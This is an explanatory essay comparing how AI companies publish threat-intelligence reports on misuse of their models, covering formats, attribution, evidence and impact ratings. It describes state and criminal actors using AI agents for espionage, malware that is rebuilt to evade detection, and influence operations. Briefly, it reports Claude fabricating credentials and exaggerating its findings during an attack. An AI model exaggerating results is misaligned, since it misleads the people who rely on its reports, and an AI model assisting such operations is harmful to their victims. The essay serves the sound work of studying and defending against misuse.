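# How AI companies' public reports on the misuse of their models differ

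## Who publishes misuse reports and what each company can see

A misuse report is a company's public account of people who used its AI models or platform for harm, and of what the company did about them. Security staff often call it a threat-intelligence report. It covers threat actors, who can be state intelligence services, criminal gangs or individuals. The harms include hacking, fraud and influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Meta all publish such reports. Each chose to start, and decided for itself how often to publish and how much to show.

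Misuse requires a person who is responsible for it, which separates these reports from accounts of a model's own misbehaviour. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers people's hostile use of AI and excludes what Meta calls "AI-driven incidents or unintended behavior". It refers readers to a separate post about Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model that interacted with a real website during a security test because an outside testing environment was set up incorrectly. The distinction is harder to see when AI agents carry out most of an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage actor whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. This is still misuse because a person chose the targets and designed the agents to rebuild the malware.

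### How a company makes one

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the work on its *Threat Intelligence* page as six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Anthropic detects misuse through its own tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public material. A case that nobody detects cannot reach a report. Investigators then review the activity to learn what the actor was doing and how, which can take them well outside their company's product. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a sham think tank, the International Burke Institute. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on its website came from elsewhere on the internet.

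Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, and Anthropic attempts it only "where the evidence allows". Disruption means banning the accounts, which cuts the actor off from only that company's product. Meta openly acknowledges how little this can achieve. It reports that after years of pressure, the people behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian influence campaign, split their work into smaller and more varied campaigns.

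Strengthening means using the findings to improve classifiers (automatic filters for harmful requests), policies and product safeguards. The last step is sharing the findings with governments, other investigators and the public, which Anthropic does "when relevant". So a case can go through the first five steps without anyone outside the company hearing of it. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse".

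Published reports can help other companies' investigators too. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI credited an Anthropic report with helping it connect two cases. The influence operation that Anthropic had exposed involved the same actor that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier under the name "A2Z".

### Meta's series, from 2017

The oldest series began with reports on fake accounts, not chatbots. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) dates the company's public threat reporting to 2017, when Meta first described a covert Russian network linked to the Internet Research Agency. Meta calls it "coordinated inauthentic behavior" when groups of accounts work together under false identities to mislead people.

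Meta keeps a dated list of these publications. The list begins in September 2017, and its early entries cover single takedowns, country by country. Monthly reports followed in 2020 and 2021. The first "Adversarial Threat Report" appeared in December 2021, and the series was quarterly from April 2022 until May 2025. That August Meta announced a change of format, and in December it issued one report for the second and third quarters. Since then the reports have come twice a year. The first-half edition appeared on 11 March 2026, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

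Meta's own list of these reports, last updated in May 2026, does not include the second-half edition dated August 2026, but the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, hosts a copy. "Second half" refers to when Meta published the report, although the investigations took place mainly in the first half of the year.

This series began covering AI late. The edition for the last quarter of 2024 covered takedowns in Benin, Ghana and China and gave an update on Doppelganger. A year later, Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) had a separate section on AI threats. In the August 2026 edition, AI security is one of five subjects, alongside fraud, influence operations, terrorist organisations and companies that sell surveillance, so readers who want to know how people misuse Meta's models must pick that out from the rest.

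### February 2024 and the series that followed

Reports centred on AI models began on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI published paired blog posts (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models*, 2024). Microsoft tracked more than 300 threat actors at the time. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), its analysts collected activity from infrastructure they already knew belonged to attackers, then passed it to OpenAI so that OpenAI could look for abuse on its own platform.

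The posts covered five groups:

- Forest Blizzard, a unit of Russian military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar imaging.
- Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for experts on the country and drafted material that would probably serve to deceive them.
- Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, wrote phishing emails and sought help with avoiding detection.
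- Charcoal Typhoon, linked to the Chinese state, used models for scripting, translation and research into security tools.
- Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, translated technical papers and asked for code with possible malicious intent, which the model declined to write.

Microsoft described each group's history and usual targets, and classified the group's uses of AI by technique. It didn't say how many accounts were involved or quote any prompts. OpenAI published a shorter post, in which it described what each group had done in about a sentence and said it had closed the accounts. Neither company had seen a significant attack that relied on the models.

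Microsoft also promised that day to notify other AI providers when it found threat actors using their services, and to tell the public, "as appropriate", about the "nature and extent" of such use within its own systems.

OpenAI went on to publish reports regularly. Its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) came out that May. A year after the first post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish reports of this kind. OpenAI published collections of cases every four months from February 2025 to February 2026. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) is typical. Its ten case studies include fraudulent job applicants, hackers and a scam.

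After its collection of 25 February 2026, OpenAI switched to shorter reports. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) covered two groups of accounts from China. The August report covered only the Burke Institute, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (8 October) covered one Russian and one Iranian operation. These reports come out faster, but all three are about influence operations, whereas the collections also included hacking and fraud. OpenAI also republishes single cases as separate web pages, as it did with *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), so a careless count would include some cases twice.

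Microsoft continues to report on misuse in its security blog and its annual Digital Defense Report. The blog's February 2024 post now opens with a pointer to *AI as tradecraft* (Microsoft, 2026), published on 6 March. The latest Digital Defense Report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and has a chapter on AI. Cox (2026) introduced it on 1 October in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*. The March post and the report are both mainly surveys of trends. The post describes how attackers use AI at each stage of an intrusion but seldom names the AI service involved. Where it names OpenAI, the example is one Microsoft had already described in 2024, Emerald Sleet's research into a known software flaw. The post also gives no figures for misuse of Microsoft's own AI services, so the company's reporting has been less detailed than the wording of its 2024 promise suggested.

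In January 2025, Google published its first report on how attackers used its own model, Gemini. It published again in November 2025 and in 2026. Anthropic has published at irregular intervals, in March, August and November 2025 and September 2026. Its latest report describes the period covered in three ways: "the past eight months" in the introduction, "the past six months" in the section on hacking, and December 2025 to August 2026 for the cases.

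| Publisher | First report | Latest report | Frequency | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | September 2017 | August 2026 | Monthly in 2020–21, quarterly from 2022, twice a year since 2026 | Long report on all threats to its platforms, with a section on AI |
| OpenAI | 14 February 2024 | 8 October 2026 | Every four months from February 2025 to February 2026; three shorter reports since June 2026 | Collections of cases, then reports on one or two campaigns |
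| Microsoft | 14 February 2024 | 1 October 2026 | Occasional blog posts and a yearly report | Mostly surveys of trends |
| Google | January 2025 | 2026 | Irregular | Reports from its threat-intelligence group |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | September 2026 | Irregular | Mostly collections of cases |

### What each company can see

A model provider sees what users type and what the model answers, but often can't see what happens next. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI could tell that the operators wrote in Russian, hid their location and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their origin. Its investigators had to find the posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, as any outsider might, to learn how the output was used. OpenAI's models had not produced the institute's articles. Some real people in Israel also seemed to represent the institute, and OpenAI wrote that it could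 not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

Even more of the Latin American operation that OpenAI exposed in October took place outside ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that a fake research centre recruited local people, who apparently did real research without knowing that Russians were in charge. Much of what the centre published was these recruits' own work rather than AI text.

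A provider can see much more of an attack when its model acts as an agent. When Claude runs commands on a victim's network, the results pass through Anthropic's systems. This is presumably why Anthropic can report that the Russian espionage actor targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from an African government body. A provider that sees only requests for help with a script would not have these figures.

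But even this view is incomplete. Intruders at an energy company "claimed" that they could control the current in customers' electric-car chargers, and Anthropic does not confirm this. Another attacker worked for about three weeks with an AI access key stolen from a victim, and traffic sent with a stolen key arrives under the legitimate customer's name.

Meta is in almost the opposite position, because it sees accounts, posts, devices and registrations but often not which model wrote a text or made a picture. For example, it removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated images to find victims for gift-card fraud. Meta could trace the coded strings in the captions and the small number of devices behind the accounts, and it linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria, but it does not name the image generator. The fraud took place after the victims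 had left for other sites, where Meta could no longer follow them.

Meta also runs a chatbot, Meta AI, and has begun to publish what it sees there. Over about a month, nearly 92% of the prompts that its hacking classifier flagged were requests to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), and 1% were requests for help with avoiding detection. Meta infers that most of these users are still building tools and not yet attacking. That may be right, but Meta also cautions that what it observes "is shaped by where and how we look". Attackers could equally be doing the later work with other tools, or phrasing their requests so innocently that the classifier misses them.

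Microsoft and Google have a third kind of evidence because they defend customers as well as supplying AI. Microsoft examines malicious emails, stolen identities and malware on the machines it protects. It can therefore observe an attack without seeing the prompts, but then it has to infer what part AI played. In *AI as tradecraft*, for instance, Microsoft judged that a North Korean group had written malware with AI help, partly because the code contained emoji and chatty comments. Those clues are reasonable but weaker than a record of the conversation. Google runs Gemini and also investigates break-ins for clients through its Mandiant unit, so in principle it can see both an attacker's prompts and the resulting attack.

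Sometimes two companies see different parts of the same operation. The Russian actor in Anthropic's September report hijacked guest Wi-Fi at hotels to infect the devices of people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described that method of theft and malware delivery in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic could add how the actor used Claude to build and maintain its tools. The two reports together give a fuller account of the operation, but a tally that treats them as separate cases would count it twice.

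### Companies outside the five

This kind of matching works only between companies that publish, and attackers also use other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. In the October 2025 collection, a group of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT to research further automation through DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could report the request, but only whoever ran the DeepSeek model could have known what the group did with the answer. If the group ran a downloadable model on its own computers, no company had a record of that use.

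The five publishers are a small part of the industry. Readers cannot tell whether a firm with no misuse reports has few abusers or has many and does not look for them.

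## How a single case is written up

The companies that publish misuse reports do not share a format for writing up a case. OpenAI's layout is the most regular. Its June 2025 collection uses four headings: actor, behavior, completions and impact. "Actor" covers who held the banned accounts, as far as OpenAI knows. "Behavior" covers how these people worked, both inside and outside ChatGPT. "Completions" covers what the models produced, and "impact" covers what came of it.

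One example is the case OpenAI calls "High Five". Under "actor", OpenAI connects the accounts to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. Under "behavior", it says the users asked ChatGPT to analyse posts about President Marcos and suggest themes for replies, then to write short comments in bulk, and finally to draft sales pitches for the campaign. The "completions" were comments that praised Marcos or attacked his vice-president, Sara Duterte. As for impact, none of the comments OpenAI found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares.

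This layout suits influence operations better than hacking. An influence operation has an audience, so OpenAI can report views and followers under "impact" and rate the operation on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation has spread. In the hacking cases of October 2025, OpenAI uses the same heading to report that it closed the accounts, passed technical details to partners and found no evidence that its models had given the attackers new capabilities. These entries don't describe the effect on victims. Comparing the "impact" fields across OpenAI's cases would therefore mean comparing audience sizes with enforcement actions.

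By August 2026 OpenAI had replaced the two middle headings with "AI activity" and "non-AI activity". In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI lists the social media posts and the logos for a dozen Telegram channels as AI activity, and the website and its index of national "sovereignty", which flattered Russia, as non-AI activity. The new headings are better because readers can see at once how small ChatGPT's part was.

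Anthropic writes up its larger cases as narratives. The first case in its August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* concerns an extortionist it calls GTG-2002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for an actor it has seen abusing AI. After a summary and key findings, Anthropic describes the attack in five phases: finding targets, breaking in, building malware, stealing and sorting data, and extortion. It notes the AI's role in each phase, then ends with implications and mitigation. The phases vary by crime. For job fraud, they are inventing a persona, applying, keeping the job and earning money.

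Shorter cases in the same report have an actor profile, a list of tactics and a paragraph on impact. These also need careful reading. In one case, Anthropic blocked North Korean hackers before they had sent any prompts, so the list of tactics covers what they "may have intended" to do with Claude. In another, a criminal used Claude to profile people from stolen browser data. The impact paragraph for that case discusses how AI changes the analysis of stolen data but doesn't give the number of victims.

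Google's January 2025 report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, separates hacking from influence operations and sorts each by country rather than by case. For each country, it gives the number of groups that used Gemini and lists what they asked for. Google counted more than 20 hacking groups from China, more than 10 from Iran, nine from North Korea and three from Russia. A chart sorts the requests into seven stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. The report singles out some groups, such as APT42, which accounted for over 30% of the Gemini use by Iranian hacking groups. Readers can learn what Iranian hackers want from a chatbot, but they can seldom follow one operation from start to finish.

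Later Google reports sort findings first by type of activity and then by named group. The November 2025 edition of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* also has a table of five malware families with the status of each. Google had observed three in real operations and classed two as experimental. A status field like this would be useful in more reports because it helps keep readers from mistaking a prototype for malware used in an attack.

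Sorting by activity splits the account of one group across several places. In the February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), APT42 appears under phishing and again under tool development. Many entries end with the same stock sentence, in which Google reports acting against the group by "disabling the assets associated with this activity" but does not give the number of accounts or the date. Google gave more detail about an attempt at distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It reported the scale (over 100,000 prompts), the intent and the outcome. The latest edition, dated 16 November 2026, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

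Meta's quarterly reports gave a fixed set of facts about each covert network: its country of origin, the countries it targeted, how many accounts and Pages Meta removed, how many followers they had, and how much they spent on advertising. None of these facts is about AI, but they are easier to compare than anything in the other companies' templates because Meta can get most of the figures directly from its own systems.

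### Names for the same attackers

Microsoft names groups after weather, and the second word gives the country: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran. Google gives established government-backed groups an APT ("advanced persistent threat") number and uses UNC numbers for clusters of activity it has not yet categorised. It often adds a second name, such as FROZENLAKE for APT28 and MASAN for UNC1069 in November 2025. Microsoft's name for APT28 is Forest Blizzard, one of the five groups in the February 2024 post, and a reader who didn't know this would count one group as two.

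OpenAI tends to nickname the operation rather than the people behind it. "High Five" refers to the campaign's five TikTok channels and its many emoji. "VAGue Focus" combines the names of two front organisations, Visionary Advisory Group and Focus Lens News. OpenAI often borrows names for hackers from security firms. One Chinese-language case in its October 2025 collection has two, UNK_DROPPITCH from Proofpoint and UTA0388 from Volexity. Anthropic uses numbers, which are neutral but easy to confuse. GTG-2002 is the extortionist, while GTG-20006 is the Russian espionage actor from the September 2026 report.

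A dictionary of aliases would only partly solve the problem, because each company defines a group by the activity it has seen, and another company with different evidence may define it differently. For instance, the May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes "notable overlaps" between a Chinese cluster called UNC5673 and another called TEMP.Hex, but Google does not treat them as one group.

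### How sure the companies are

OpenAI uses words to express how confident it is in an attribution. It says the Burke Institute accounts "very likely originated in Russia". US intelligence agencies use "very likely" for a probability of 80 to 95%, but OpenAI gives no figure. Apart from the Russian prompts, one clue was an article on the institute's website that referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the phrase looks like a machine translation of "traffic-light coalition". OpenAI names only a place of origin and does not say that the Russian government ran the operation.

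OpenAI is fairly careful to say what it can't establish. In one June 2025 case, a user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI reported the claim but said it had no independent evidence for it. In October, it described Korean-language malware developers whose language, active hours and interests were all consistent with North Korea. Their activity also overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix had reported, but OpenAI wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution".

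Google usually starts with groups it already tracks and looks up what they did with Gemini, so it knows (or believes it knows) who they are before it reads a prompt. It is more often unsure about their purpose. When a Chinese group pasted in code and asked Gemini to convert it, Google could not tell what the group wanted the code for. It also could not explain why Russian hackers used Gemini so little. They might have wanted to avoid Western monitoring, used Russian or locally run models, or preferred another Western product.

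A company's stated confidence can also be about something other than who was responsible. In May 2026, Google had "high confidence" that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Google based this judgement about AI's role on features of the code, such as its textbook style and an invented severity score. It did not name the criminals, and it did not believe that the model was Gemini. Grouping all "high confidence" claims together would therefore mix claims about who did something with claims about how they did it.

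Anthropic often uses the phrase "consistent with". In August 2025, it described a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure by an actor whose methods, language and targets were "consistent with Chinese APT operations". This is a weak claim, because the same evidence may also fit other explanations. Some of the usual clues are also becoming less useful. Anthropic warned in the same report that code written with AI reflects the AI's style, which makes its author harder to identify. A year later, it added that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, since lone criminals can now run campaigns that once took a skilled team. Investigators will presumably have to rely more on account records and infrastructure, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

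### When two reports describe the same actor

OpenAI is the only source for the match between its A2Z case and the operation that Anthropic exposed. It wrote only that the operation "was linked to the same actor", with links to Anthropic's March 2025 report and its own report of October 2024. It doesn't say whether the connection is a shared account, a website or something else, so readers can't check it. The match is between actors, so the two cases still count as two operations, though by one actor. OpenAI made the connection only after both original reports had come out, so neither report mentions it.

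Anthropic calls its attribution of GTG-20006 "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also connects the case to a method, the hotel Wi-Fi attack that Microsoft had described as CaptiveCrunch. A shared method is weaker evidence than a shared identity, since attackers copy each other. Together, the two connections make a good case that Anthropic and Microsoft were watching the same people, but Anthropic does not say so outright.

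An AI company can match its accounts to activity elsewhere more firmly when the same concrete trace, such as an email address, appears in both. In the UNK_DROPPITCH case, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from at least one email address that was also used to register a ChatGPT account, so OpenAI could connect its accounts to the activity that Proofpoint and Volexity had described. Google can sometimes make such a match on its own. In its February 2026 edition, it reports that a group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them.

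A reader can match cases across companies if one company announces the match, or if both use the same outside name or publish the same trace, but not just because the stories are similar.

### Labels for techniques

Security teams already have a shared vocabulary for attacks in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It distinguishes an attacker's aims at each stage, called tactics, from the ways to achieve them, called techniques. Each technique has a code, such as T1566 for phishing, that means the same thing in every report.

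ATT&CK records what attackers do, but mostly not what help they got from a model. Microsoft's February 2024 post therefore proposed AI-specific labels for attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" and "LLM-supported social engineering" (LLM stands for large language model). OpenAI adopted this approach, and many of its cases have a table with the user's activity in one column and an "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category" in the other. Despite the name, OpenAI's link for this framework leads to Microsoft's post, not to MITRE.

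The labels make OpenAI's hacking cases easier to scan, but they are broad and have no codes. In the June 2025 collection, OpenAI files a tool that keeps a computer awake under "LLM Aided Development", a label that would also fit a far more harmful program.

Anthropic has used ATT&CK itself to show the breadth of an actor's activity, saying that the actor in the Vietnamese campaign used Claude in 12 of the catalogue's 14 tactics. A single question about a tactic could count as much toward that figure as months of work on it. Anthropic describes six kinds of activity in the case but gives no ATT&CK codes, so a reader can't tell which two tactics are missing.

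Google gives the codes in an appendix to its May 2026 edition, which lists 13 entries from ATT&CK and 12 from MITRE ATLAS, a related catalogue for threats that involve AI systems. Google compiled both tables for the whole report, and many rows refer only to "threat actors", so a reader can't rebuild one group's profile from them. Some behaviour also appears in both tables. For example, attackers downloaded free software for managing many AI accounts at once, and Google lists this under a different code in each table. Adding up the entries would therefore overstate the variety of what Google saw.

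### One scheme in three reports

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and the workers send their wages to the regime. Google estimated that the scheme involved thousands of workers and hundreds of affected companies in the US. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported on it within eight months, so comparing their reports is a fair way to see what their templates have in common.

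| Field | OpenAI, June 2025 | Anthropic, August 2025 | Google, January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates of the activity | No, only a comparison with a February report | No | No |
| Number of accounts | No | Only "a large number" | No |
| Model used | ChatGPT, no version | Claude, no version | Gemini web application, no version |
| Prompts | Described | Simulated examples | Topics listed |
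| Outputs | Described by type | Described, with percentages for types of use | Described by type |
| Outcome | OpenAI says it cannot assess success | Jobs and income, partly from outside sources | Only for the scheme as a whole |
| Technical indicators | No, only names of tools | No | No, only names of other services the workers used |
| Sharing with authorities | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

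All three leave out dates, an exact number of accounts and technical indicators (traces such as domain names, which others could look for on their own systems). A reader would need these to find out whether the same people appear in more than one report. The only date for Google's research comes from the press. A spokesperson told TechTarget that it covered 2024.

The companies also differ in what they are sure of. Google knew that the users were North Korean government-backed groups, but their requests were ordinary ones about cover letters, salaries and jobs on LinkedIn, so it judged them "likely related" to the scheme. OpenAI saw much more suspicious behaviour, such as automated résumé writing and plans to have people in the US receive company laptops. But it could not determine the users' location or nationality, and wrote only that their behaviour matched activity that others had attributed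 to North Korea. Anthropic expresses no doubt about who the users were or whether they were part of the scheme, and refers to "North Korean operatives" throughout.

Anthropic also makes the strongest claim of the three, that these workers depend completely on AI to do their jobs. It found that 61% of their activity on Claude was front-end development (the visible parts of websites and apps), 26% other programming, 10% interview preparation and 3% back-end development. It does not say whether these are shares of prompts, conversations or accounts. About 80% of the use appeared to come from people who already had jobs. The simulated prompts include very basic questions, such as how to use Outlook, which suggests that some of these workers lacked skills their jobs required. Complete dependence is harder to show, because Anthropic sees what people ask Claude but not the work they do without it.

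Anthropic relies on outside sources for what the scheme achieved. Its statement that the workers hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies comes from public reporting, and its estimate that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year comes from the FBI. OpenAI left open what the scheme achieved, which makes its case look less substantial but may only mean that it kept to its own evidence.

It isn't clear whether the three reports describe parts of one workforce or separate teams. OpenAI distinguishes core operators, who ran the scheme, from probable contractors, who filled in applications and answered interview questions. Some of the people posing as applicants may have been in Africa. Anthropic mostly describes people who had already been hired, and Google describes job research by hacking groups it was already tracking.

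A company with a blank in the table may still know about the scheme. Google covers it in reports outside its AI series. One of these, *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale* (Collier, 2025), describes a rise in active operations in Europe. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting, then identified more with information from private partners. So companies do help one another match accounts in this scheme, but readers can't see that work.

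## What evidence is shown and how impact is judged

Outsiders can check influence cases more easily than hacking cases, because propaganda has to appear in public to work. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI linked to the institute's web pages and set copied articles beside their originals, so readers could repeat the comparison themselves. The institute credited a paper on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor to someone at Nottingham, but an emeritus professor at Bradford wrote it. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

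Other organisations added evidence. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of it. UNICEF denied being a partner. Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI, and said the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers on genuine research sites. Together, this is strong evidence that the institute was a sham, but the claim that Russians ran the ChatGPT accounts still depends mostly on records that only OpenAI holds.

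OpenAI's October 2026 report is less consistent in what readers can check. "Dark Clark", the Russian operation in Latin America, left public traces. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) mentions an article by Lupa Media about a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador was using shell companies to recruit its citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, the Bolivian government publicly denied a fake audio clip about cutting off water to La Paz. For "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation in the same report, OpenAI counted almost 100 articles by fake journalists in about a dozen outlets but, as Antoniuk points out, did not name the outlets, so readers can't look up the articles.

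In a hacking case, the evidence is in the AI company's logs and on the victim's network. An outsider can check it only if the company publishes technical indicators or names a victim who can confirm the attack. Anthropic's September 2026 report refers to victims as "a technology provider" or "an airline". There are good reasons not to name them, but outsiders then can't ask them to confirm the attacks. Anthropic is much more open in its influence cases, where it names the firms it holds responsible, links to archived pages and shows a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matches Claude's text exactly.

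Meta's August 2026 edition gives the size of the networks that Meta removed, but outsiders can't check the count because the accounts no longer exist. They also can't test the classifier used to produce its figures about Meta AI prompts. Microsoft's latest report contains few cases to check. Google's latest edition includes misuse of other companies' tools, where Google would not normally have the prompts. It can still have the malware, and other researchers may be able to obtain the same file and judge whether the code looks AI-written, as Google did with the attack code in its May edition. However, they can't tell from the code's style how much help the attacker needed.

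### The dispute over GTG-1002

These limits caused an argument in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to GTG-1002, which it considers a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the group tried to break into around 30 targets, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did "80 to 90 percent" of the intrusion work independently.

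Both figures are easy to misread. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* refers to at least 30 breached organisations, but 30 is the number of targets, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The percentage covers the intrusions and apparently leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic's diagram of the attack also shows at least four points where a human checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work. The checks were necessary because Claude sometimes made up credentials or exaggerated its findings. Even so, Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

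Anthropic also corrected its announcement the next day. It had written that the attack made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Security researchers objected mainly to what Anthropic's report left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it had no indicators of compromise and that existing tools could detect the techniques it described. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. She wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. SC Media noted that Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attribution without explaining its method.

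Klein answered some of this in the interview. Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. To support the attribution, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that could not be made public.

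*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, defends the AI companies. It argues that critics judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports as though the companies were security vendors, which they are not. It adds that only model providers can see this kind of misuse, so nobody else could report it if they stopped publishing. Forrester also says that the reports are marketing, designed to show customers that the companies detect and stop abuse.

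This is a reasonable defence of publishing imperfect reports, but it doesn't address Beaumont's criticism. Anthropic had the indicators and chose to keep them private, so a lack of security expertise wasn't the problem. Publishing them, though, would not have settled the claim that attracted most attention, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. A list of addresses could help a company find the attackers on its network, but only the kind of detail Easterly asked for could show how much of the work Claude did.

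Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses much of Beaumont's complaint. Its chapter on hacking has indicator sections for five of the six groups, including the attackers' internet addresses and domains and the places where they sent stolen data. The exception is GTG-10007, a team of Chinese-speaking operators that targeted roughly fifty organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product that Anthropic does not name.

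Without indicators or named victims, readers have only Anthropic's wording to go on, and it is confusing. Anthropic says that the group took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, but also that the group's hands-on efforts were "exclusively" against victims in China. These statements could both be true if automated workflows took the records, but Anthropic does not say whether they did.

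Indicators are also losing some of their value, because an actor like GTG-20006, whose AI agents rebuild its malware after detection, can quickly make a published file fingerprint useless. As for Easterly's questions, Anthropic now lists the reusable instructions that attackers wrote for their AI agents and distinguishes operations that a human directed from those that ran unattended. But it gives no rates of failure or human intervention, so outsiders still can't work out how reliable the agents were.

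### The Breakout Scale

Influence operations at least have a shared measure of impact. In *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020), Nimmo proposed six categories based on evidence that researchers can observe as an operation unfolds. The lower three depend on how many platforms and communities the content reaches, and the upper three on who picks it up outside social media. Nimmo now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, which uses the scale regularly, and Anthropic also uses it.

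| Category | What it requires | A case from OpenAI | A case from Anthropic, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform | A campaign on X against OpenAI itself | Bulk political tweets in Kenya |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | "High Five" | An Iranian exile opposition network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low end) | Fake news videos in Bangladesh |
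| Four | Mainstream media amplify the content | "Bogus Bylines" | Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" | None |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None | None |

It is difficult to tell whether an audience is real. "Sneer Review", a probably Chinese operation in OpenAI's June 2025 collection, posted a TikTok video smearing the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. OpenAI saw its models generate 220 comments for this campaign, and the video displayed 199. OpenAI concluded that most of the visible engagement was AI-generated. This inference is sensible, but the two totals alone don't prove it, because some of the 220 comments may never have appeared on the video.

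The "Sneer Review" operation's two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and its main X account typically got around 10,000 views per post. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three if those figures were authentic, and lower if the likes and views were fake, as the comments were.

A high view count doesn't guarantee a high impact rating. At least one video from "High Five", the campaign praising President Marcos of the Philippines, had over a million views, yet OpenAI put the operation in Category Two because there was little sign that real people had shared its content. On Facebook, the operation wrote several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one news post. OpenAI could compare the two figures because the total was public, and the comparison is more informative than the number of comments the model produced.

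Outside researchers can get a rating changed if they can see what it was based on. In October 2024 OpenAI placed "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed at Africa and the UK, in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the site owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two a year later in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025).

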